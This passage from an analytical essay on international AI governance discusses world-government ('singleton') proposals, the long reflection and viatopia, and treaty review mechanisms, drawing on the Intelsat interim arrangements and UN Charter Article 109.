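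Governments disagree publicly about how much authority over AI to give international bodies. In September 2025 the UN launched an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes as a platform for discussion. The day before the launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the US rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025).

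According to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*, the American speaker warned that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for tyranny and conquest. China's representative asked for a consensus on global governance, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework because a few countries and companies would otherwise have immense power over everyone else. Fear of domination thus led one government to oppose global rules and another to demand them. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that many other heads of state and corporate leaders at the General Assembly that week endorsed urgent international collaboration.

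The American position has since become more emphatic. In a February speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local" and that an obsession with risk becomes an excuse for centralisation. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had just called for binding safety measures, and that neither the United States nor China supported them. China does not object to international oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026).

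Not all of this is opposition to a singleton, since a government can reject a world regulator while hoping for a lead that nobody could challenge. In the same speech, Trump said that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. This doesn't mean the administration wants a singleton, because Kratsios talks about a world of sovereign nations, and a large lead in AI is not the same as control over other countries. China's attitude to UN oversight doesn't show that it wants a world government either, since a country that is behind has an interest in rules that restrain the country ahead.

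The statements are better evidence about the route in which states hand authority to an international body. They suggest that even a modest proposal may meet the same suspicion as an ambitious one. The UN had set up only a forum for discussion, but the United States responded by objecting to centralised control. The objection may be sincere, or it may be a convenient way to attack rules that the government dislikes for economic reasons. Either way, advocates of a much stronger body can expect at least as much hostility from the United States. Most American respondents in Ghassim and Pauli's survey rejected even a limited, democratic world government.

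The US government has been more willing to cooperate on particular dangers than on global AI standards. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the government was still talking to allies about coordinating their responses to certain security threats. The United States and China have also discussed notifying each other of serious AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

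The investor Peter Thiel has objected to something much closer to a singleton. In lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, he suggested that the biblical Antichrist might come to power by talking constantly about the end of the world and offering a one-world state as the way to prevent it. Press reports said he gave Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the development of advanced AI, as an example of the kind of person he had in mind. Most people won't share Thiel's theology, but the political worry doesn't depend on it. Governments have often used emergencies to justify new powers, and Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could prevent disasters. A campaign that relies on fear may therefore motivate its supporters while confirming its opponents' suspicions.

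Countries can also respond by building their own institutions. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a US-led forum that would set AI standards and make the technology available to participating countries that followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Later that month 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China. The United States was not among them, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Neither plan is for a singleton, and the Chinese organisation was not necessarily a reply to Altman. But if each great power builds its own "world" body, a single one will be harder to form later, because each will have members and officials who want to keep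 it.

### Whether to plan quietly

If announcing a goal creates opponents, a group has a reason to keep its goal secret. A few people who study possible world orders without advertising their work are unlikely to alarm anyone. But once a group begins to assemble the means of carrying out its plan, the plan becomes much harder to hide, and being discovered becomes much more dangerous.

Size is one reason a project to build a singleton would be hard to keep secret. If each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, ten people have about a 60% chance of keeping it for five years, and a hundred people have less than a 1% chance. The project would need far more than a hundred people, and rival governments would be spying on it.

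A rival that discovers secret planning would probably react worse than one that had been told openly. In the preventive-action example, open planners might lead the rival to put p at 60% and the chance that their guarantee of 35 is honest at 50%. Waiting is then worth 33.5 to the rival, so it doesn't attack. Secret planners might keep p down to 20%, which makes waiting worth 42. If the rival finds out, it may raise p to 80% and put the chance that the guarantee is honest at 10%, since the planners have been deceiving it. Waiting is then worth 20, so the rival attacks.

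Secrecy can still be the better gamble for planners whose promises nobody would believe, because openness would provoke an immediate attack. These planners have the most to gain from hiding, and they are also the ones other people most need to know about.

Concealment can also prevent a bargain that both sides would have preferred. According to Fearon, Russia refused to compromise with Japan before their war of 1904 because it was confident of winning. Japan's military knew the odds were about even, partly because it had much better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them this, and revealing its war plans would have made winning harder. In 1914 the German chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria's plans against Serbia and pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation. As a result,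 the British foreign secretary may not have realised until late in the crisis that Germany needed a stronger warning.

Keeping a plan secret causes problems even if it never leaks. Outsiders can't correct mistakes in a plan they haven't seen, and a small group that chose its own members is likely to share blind spots. Lost legitimacy is even harder to repair, because people who learn that a few strangers settled the world's constitution without them may reject it even if they would have accepted the same terms in an open negotiation.

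A comment on *Principles for the AGI race*, another LessWrong post, recommends an option short of full publicity. A small group of trusted people, chosen in a way the wider public can see, would examine an organisation's actions very closely. Auditors and some nonprofit boards work this way. The arrangement would let a project keep dangerous technical details secret while independent people checked its aims. It is less likely to satisfy a rival government, which would trust only inspectors it had helped to choose.

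### Promising not to seek supremacy

A leading company or country could instead declare that it will not try to dominate. Altman came close at the Security Council in September 2026, when he said that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful AI models to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*. News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, agreed that no single actor should dominate AI.

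Statements like these are welcome but very easy to make. In Fearon's model, an announcement changes nothing if the state loses nothing by making it, because a state will say whatever gets the best response and its rival knows this. Rivals may disbelieve even true statements. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Promises of restraint are also hard to believe because an honest leader and a would-be dictator would make the same ones. An admission of wanting supremacy is easier to believe, since it is much less obvious why anyone would invent it.

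A company's conduct may also match its promise only loosely. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that OpenAI says it wants to spread power over superintelligence among the public, but mainly describes giving people access to AI. OpenAI could give people access and still be the central provider.

Renouncing supremacy is more convincing when it involves a sacrifice that others can see. Amodei told the Council that countries need ways to verify one another's commitments, and suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. MacAskill suggests that the United States could pledge to build only a certain amount of new power generation each year and keep to it, in the hope that China would do the same. A rival can count power stations fairly easily. But MacAskill thinks that better software alone might produce huge advances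 in AI, so a country could keep this pledge and still pull far ahead.

A sincere promise not to pursue a singleton could also help a less scrupulous competitor. If the most trustworthy of three competitors gives up the race, the other two may be more likely to produce a singleton, and a worse one. The promise would be safer if it lapsed when others broke theirs, but each side would then need to be able to tell a real violation from an excuse.

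Someone who believes the world will eventually need a singleton can't honestly promise to oppose every kind, but they could promise never to impose one and never to support one that gave their own country or company control. This would give rivals less to fear only if the promise also limited what that person built, because a rival that sees an overwhelming lead developing has reason to act, whatever anyone has said about how they will use it.

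## Settling the process and leaving the outcome open

People could agree early on how they will make the long-run choice and leave the choice itself for later, which is a middle course between announcing a complete world order and planning nothing. Rivals who would fight over a constitution might accept a fair procedure for writing one, and people who doubt their own wisdom could leave the hardest questions to someone better informed. Drafters of national constitutions do this on a small scale when they leave subjects to future legislatures. But a procedure may favour some outcomes over others, and the people who run it may never hand over power.

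### Four versions

The most radical version leaves nearly everything to an AI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what a superintelligent AI should do once its builders had learned how to give it a stable goal. He proposed that it work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agreed. He didn't want programmers to write down a few great moral principles instead, because they might get them wrong and leave humanity stuck with the mistake.

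Yudkowsky explains "volition" with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his decision is box A and his volition is box B. The AI would have to make much longer inferences of the same kind, such as what Fred would think about justice after years of study. These inferences could fail because Fred's future views are unpredictable or because his wishes contradict one another. They could also lead to conclusions so remote that the present Fred couldn't understand them. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

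Yudkowsky calls this procedure an "initial dynamic", meaning a starting point that need not run the world forever. It would first find out what humanity would like to replace it with, which might be a different AI, a legislature or a constitution.

Toby Ord and William MacAskill would leave more of the thinking to people. In their "long reflection", humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then work out what is valuable, and only then do anything irreversible. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a research agenda that gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might have to wait. Ord has suggested that the reflection could take centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

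MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, a society well placed to find its way to a very good future. In his essay on viatopia for Forethought, he compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows a good education will help. Rawls used "primary goods" for things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill thinks societies have similar goods, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also includes conditions that help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging public debate so that better arguments tend to win. He offers viatopia as an alternative to both utopian blueprints and Popper's piecemeal reform.

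The most modest version is an interim arrangement of the kind in Forethought's draft treaty, with the permanent terms left for later talks.

| | Settled early | Left open | Who decides later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | How an AI works out humanity's wishes, and whose wishes count at first | Everything else, including whether to keep the procedure | The AI, by predicting what people would want |
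| Long reflection | No irreversible steps until the thinking is done | What is valuable, and what to do about it | Humanity, by a method still to be chosen |
| Viatopia | Conditions that would help a society with almost any aim | The destination | The people living under those conditions |
| Interim arrangement | Temporary powers and votes, and a promise of new talks | The permanent terms | The parties to the agreement |

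### A starting point nobody would fight over

Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that would give people no motive to fight over the initial dynamic. He imagined a man, Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world. Other people might sympathise with Dennis's method even if they rejected his claim, but Yudkowsky would delete each adviser's own name from their advice. An adviser who can't ask for the world personally has no reason to want the programmers to listen to people like Dennis.

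He then imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, so they would do better to tell him to rely on a wiser version of himself and to include the whole world in the calculation. Since they would like their enemy to follow this advice, they have a reason to follow it themselves.

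The argument can persuade only people who suspect they might be wrong, which excludes Dennis. Yudkowsky doesn't claim more than this. He says he doesn't know whether the remaining cautious projects would still have anything to fight over.

Their agreement might also rest on optimism. The al-Qaeda programmers accept the procedure partly because they expect a wiser humanity to embrace Islam, while Christians and atheists might accept it because they expect a wiser humanity to adopt their own views. If three groups with incompatible beliefs each see a 70% chance that the procedure will prove them right, at least two of them are overconfident. All three can agree to the procedure, but they may resume their dispute once they learn the result.

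Yudkowsky came close to this problem when he considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted, and either approve it or stop everything. This would help to catch mistakes, but it would also give the losing side a chance to reject the outcome. He would not want terrorists to look ahead, discover that everyone ends up an atheist, and feel tempted to meddle.

Rival governments would have a more practical worry, because they would need to believe that the builders had used this procedure and not their own wishes, and the builders might not be sure of this themselves. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the proposal is meant for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals, and a rival would need the same confidence in the builders' work.

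### Who would enforce a long reflection

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that a long reflection would need a world government. The forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his argument at length. Hanson points out that many small choices tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could undo only at enormous cost. Nobody decided to rebuild the world's cities around the car, for example, but reversing that now would be extremely expensive. An authority that prevented all such changes for centuries would have to interfere in far more of life than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics.

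He also doubts that the reflection would end. People would get used to a static world in which they mostly discussed values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever.

One reply in the discussion is that a long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. The answer was that reversibility depends on how much people will sacrifice to undo a change, and that if they will sacrifice enough, hardly anything except extinction is clearly irreversible. That seems right as a point about definitions, but in practice governments could still agree on a short list of changes to forbid, such as sending colonists to other stars or building a regime designed to last forever. Hanson's objection is much weaker against a short list than against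 a ban on everything that would be very hard to undo.

Even a short list would need worldwide enforcement, since a single launch might be enough to defeat it. An authority that could stop any state from launching, and protect itself while doing so, would have much of a singleton's power. The long reflection is therefore probably a singleton, or something close to one, rather than an alternative to one. Its job would be narrow, and it would promise to let people choose its successor.

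Another commenter was less worried about a static society, because technology hardly changed for most of human history and plenty of people today resist change. This is some reason to think people could put up with a long reflection. But if people like stability that much, Hanson is more likely to be right that they would never end the reflection.

Several defenders argued that the alternatives to a reflection are worse, because without one AI might destroy humanity, or economic competition among digital minds might change people's values beyond recognition. This is a reason to want a reflection, but it doesn't show that one is likely to happen. One sceptic used the example of ageing, arguing that governments could hardly fund research on Alzheimer's disease while banning anything that let people live past 120 and waiting a thousand years for philosophers to decide whether a society of ageless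 people is a good idea.

Timing is also a problem. Ord puts the long reflection after humanity has greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe, so by then people would already have dealt with advanced AI somehow. A plan that starts then can't help them reach that point. One commenter suggested a moratorium of several decades on transformative AI, which might become possible if an AI catastrophe had convinced the American and Chinese governments to support it.

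Critics also disagree about what a pause would do to the quality of people's thinking. The forum post *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. *The Long (Self-)Correction* holds that humans have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy without realising how bad, and would need a long process to fix these flaws, if they can be fixed at all. On that view, people might end a reflection too early because overconfidence makes them quick to believe they have found the answer. These claims are untested, since no society has tried anything similar.

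### How a procedure can favour an outcome

Leaving the outcome open does not make a procedure neutral, even when everyone votes honestly and every vote counts equally. Imagine three groups of the same size choosing between a federation, an alliance of great powers and rule by a machine:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Federation | Alliance | Machine |
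| Group 2 | Alliance | Machine | Federation |
| Group 3 | Machine | Federation | Alliance |

Of three groups, two prefer the federation to the alliance, two prefer the alliance to the machine, and two prefer the machine to the federation. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes in effect chooses the outcome.

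The rule for stopping matters just as much. Suppose twenty blocs of countries take part in a long reflection, and each decides independently whether to end it. If all of them must agree before it can end, and each is 90% likely to be ready, it has only a 12% chance of ending. If any single bloc can end it, and each is 90% likely to want to go on, it has only a 12% chance of continuing. A majority vote avoids both extremes, but it lets the majority make an irreversible choice for everybody else.

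Yudkowsky acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He thought that different starting definitions of what people want might develop into different final ones, each best by its own standard. He was willing to accept this as long as the result was a nice place to live.

He did sensibly suggest comparing starting points by where each can lead. He rejected starting with an AI that gave every individual their own wish, because individual wishes could never rewrite the rules about how wishes interact, and so could never create a collective procedure. A collective procedure, by contrast, could later decide to give individuals complete freedom. He also wanted the first round to include only the humans alive today, who could then extend citizenship to chimpanzees if they wished. This keeps options open, but chimpanzees and future people depend on the goodwill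 of those who vote first.

It is also hard to decide how easily people should be able to change the procedure. Yudkowsky first proposed that the AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future, which would make a mistaken intervention less likely. Two days later he worried that a requirement for broad agreement would make the programmers' first attempt almost impossible to replace, because replacing it would also require broad agreement. He therefore wanted a strong enough majority to be able to rewrite all the rules. That would make an early mistake easier to fix, but would give less protection to whoever loses the vote.

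### Short terms that become long ones

MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) returns to "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers use one secure period to obtain a longer one, and adds that their power can come to cover more things as well as last longer. A group might at first only make sure it stays in office, and fix particular laws or values later. Or the whole world might agree on a few minimal norms that gradually lead to many more. Either could happen without anyone having planned it from the start.

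He then proposes using the same process for good ends. The country leading in AI might announce a one-month pause when progress became very rapid. At the end of the month its leaders could decide they needed another, and later perhaps several more. The leading country could also invite every other country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after AGI, covering matters such as the rights of AIs and the allocation of space. If a month was too short, the delegates could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and meet again. MacAskill thinks this is radical but not out of the question, whereas nobody would agree today to deliberate for centuries.

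If leaders extend a one-month pause a month at a time, with a 90% chance of each extension, it will last ten months on average. Its chance of lasting ten years is about one in 280,000. If each extension is instead twice as long as the previous term, ten extensions bring the total to about 170 years, and the chance of getting all ten is 35%. A reflection that starts with a short term can therefore become long only if the terms grow or the participants become much surer that they want to continue.

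But the longer terms also make the process dangerous. The last of those ten extensions would run for 85 years without a review. A reader of MacAskill's post objected that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions looks like a gradual slide into lock-in. The reader added that rulers who want to stay in power want the same thing throughout, while people who are deliberating may change their aims as they go, so it is less clear why one period of reflection should lead to a longer one.

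An outsider would find it hard to judge those motives, since a ruling group could also say that it needed more time to think. It would be easier to judge who gains from another term. If the people who vote on the extension hold more power under the temporary terms, they have a reason to conclude that they need more time. This concern applies to Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project, which would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, under temporary rules. The proposal aims to prevent the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, but the project's members would still be deciding whether to replace the rules that had put them in charge.

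### Intelsat kept its promise late

Intelsat, the international satellite project that Forethought uses as a model, did replace its temporary rules. In 1964 the United States was far ahead of its allies in communications satellites and wanted a quick success in the space race. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with about 60% of the votes, and that a cap on the share for new members meant it could never fall below 50.5%. The promise to renegotiate the temporary rules was largely a concession to the Europeans, who expected to have a stronger position once their technology had improved.

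The other members had some influence in the meantime. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the support of members with at least 12.5 percentage points of the vote besides the American share, so some Europeans had to agree. If the members were deadlocked for sixty days over certain budgets, contracts or launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many, so their votes and the American share were then enough to approve a launch that the Europeans had delayed.

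The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) shows how the members planned to replace the interim arrangements. Their committee had to recommend permanent ones by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members would try to bring the new terms into force by 1 January 1970. They also settled a few principles in advance. The permanent organisation had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect the first members' investments, and give all its members some say in general policy.

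However, the agreement had no expiry date. It stayed in force until its replacement took effect, so the United States would have kept its majority if the talks had failed. It was also vague about the handover. The American delegation complained in a draft paper (COMSAT, 1969) that the interim agreements did not specify when the new arrangements would count as in force, or what would happen to members who chose not to continue.

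The committee reported on time and the conference opened in February 1969, but the negotiators needed two more years. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, a working group turned it into a draft, and the final conference agreed on a text in May 1971. The new terms came into force in February 1973, three years after the target date. They capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it.

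This is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes honour a promise to give up control, but weaker evidence that the other members joined because the terms were temporary. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system and realised they couldn't, so they might have accepted fairly poor permanent terms too. The United States also lost less than the figures suggest, because by 1973 it had already made the early decisions it cared about most, such as which type of satellite to use.

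### The review conference that never met

The founders of the United Nations also promised to review their work. Article 109 of the Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, allows two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council to call a conference to review the whole document. No permanent member can veto the conference, but any change it recommends takes effect only if two-thirds of UN members ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Council.

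The founders added that if no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the question of calling one would go on that session's agenda automatically. A simple majority of the Assembly, together with any seven Council members, could then call it. Sharei (2026), in *Reviving Article 109*, describes this as the promise that weaker countries received in 1945 in exchange for accepting the veto. Sharei is campaigning for a review, but the provision itself suggests that the founders expected pressure for one.

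The provision worked as designed. In November 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference "at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed in December, although the Soviet Union voted against and France abstained. The Assembly then set up a committee to choose a date and renewed its mandate six times by 1965. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) records that, at the committee's meeting that year, the Soviet representative said that countries ought to comply with the Charter and that there was no justification for reviewing it. The committee recommended that the Assembly keep it in existence, this time without asking it to report back. *Reviewing the UN Charter* (Ryan, 2026) notes that no conference had taken place by November 2026.

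The Charter can be amended. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. Of the permanent members, only China voted in favour, but all five had ratified the change by August 1965, and the American Senate approved it by 71 votes to none. Sharei attributes this to pressure from the many countries that had recently joined. Ryan agrees that the new membership probably changed the great powers' calculations, but adds that enlarging the Council left their veto intact.

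### What differed

| | Intelsat | UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for starting | A report by January 1969, then a conference within three months | An automatic vote in 1955 on whether to hold a conference |
| Target date for new terms | January 1970 | None |
| If talks failed | The old terms continued | The old terms continued |
| Consent needed for new terms | Two-thirds of the members | Two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members |
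| What the strongest expected | Their lead would shrink | Their veto would last as long as the Charter |

Deadlines explain part of the difference. Intelsat's members had promised to hold a conference, while the UN's had promised only to vote on whether to hold one. Once the Assembly had replaced a date with "an appropriate time", nobody could say the conference was late. But the Charter's one firm deadline did produce a favourable vote, so a better timetable would probably not have been enough.

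The veto over the result is probably more important. Governments had little reason to spend years negotiating changes that the Soviet Union could refuse to ratify. Intelsat's leading member was in a weaker position because it expected its technical lead to shrink and needed other countries to approve ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. These are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. A telephone network matters much less to a great power than the right to block decisions about war, and Intelsat began with a small group of allies.

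In both cases the old terms continued until new ones replaced them, so this default cannot explain why one promise succeeded and the other failed. But a different default might have helped the UN. Suppose a project is worth 100 units and the temporary terms give the leading member 60. If the old terms continue when talks fail, a leader with a veto will refuse anything below 60. If they lapse and each side gets only 20 on its own, the leader will accept any offer above 20. But a lapse would destroy 60 units, so even with a 10% chance of failure, the members would lose 6 units on average. A gentler rule would reduce the leader's share by a few units each year until the parties agree, which would give the leader a reason to settle without putting the whole project at risk.

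Such a rule would be especially useful for an AGI project. In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar propose fixing each country's share of the votes, so that none can gain control by adding citizens. They admit that fixed shares might become very disproportionate over time. Something similar has happened at the UN. Sharei calculates that the Security Council's permanent members had over half of the world's population in 1945 and have 26% now. In an AGI project, the countries whose shares had become too large would have the most to lose from new talks.

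Expiry is even harder for a singleton, because a lapse could leave the world with no authority. No outsider could enforce the date, so the parties would have to make the singleton's AI systems stop taking orders from the interim board when its term ended. They would also have to prevent the board from changing those systems before then.

### Whether an open-ended goal can mobilise anyone

MacAskill argues that society needs a "north star" for the transition to superintelligence, and that without one, markets and rivalry between countries will decide what happens. This argument is mainly about guiding people who already want to help, and it could be true even if viatopia never attracted anyone new. MacAskill offers no evidence that viatopia would motivate people, and the experiments on imagined societies asked people to think about much more specific societies.

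A process is probably easier to agree on than a utopia. Almost everyone wants prosperity and a low risk of catastrophe, and a socialist and a libertarian could both favour a society that debates well, because each would expect to persuade more people in it. But people who want all of these things may still disagree about policy because they have different priorities. Someone whose child is dying of an incurable disease may want AI to advance as fast as possible, while someone more worried about extinction would accept a long delay.

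Being open about the process can also deter potential supporters. A reader who liked MacAskill's proposal for a one-month pause worried that supporters of rapid technological progress would see it as the start of an indefinite one. Explaining that a short pause might be extended could therefore make it harder to build a coalition for it. The reader still thought advocates should be honest about the idea.

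Yudkowsky had almost the opposite concern. He thought arguments about what a superintelligence should do were too much fun and would draw people away from the technical work of making any such goal possible. He compared them to planning the victory party before the revolution. So even a goal that attracted great interest might produce more debate and little of the work its supporters needed.

The campaign to review the UN Charter is perhaps the closest thing to a real test of this approach, since its supporters are asking for a procedure and disagree about the result. Some governments have taken up the idea again. In November 2024 the leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for a review conference, and in September 2026 Japan's prime minister told the General Assembly that the Charter should be reviewed. So a procedural goal can win approval from countries with different interests.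 So far, though, too few countries have agreed to call the conference, even though no permanent member could veto that decision.

Ryan reports that some governments also fear an open conference could reopen existing commitments on human rights and gender equality. The ratification rules would make it hard to weaken the Charter itself, but they would not stop a conference from adopting a worse declaration. The Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (2026) argues that better-designed negotiations could make a review realistic. Ryan suggests that governments agree on the conference's scope beforehand and begin by reaffirming the Charter's purposes and principles. To win support for an open process, they would first have to promise that some matters were not up for negotiation.
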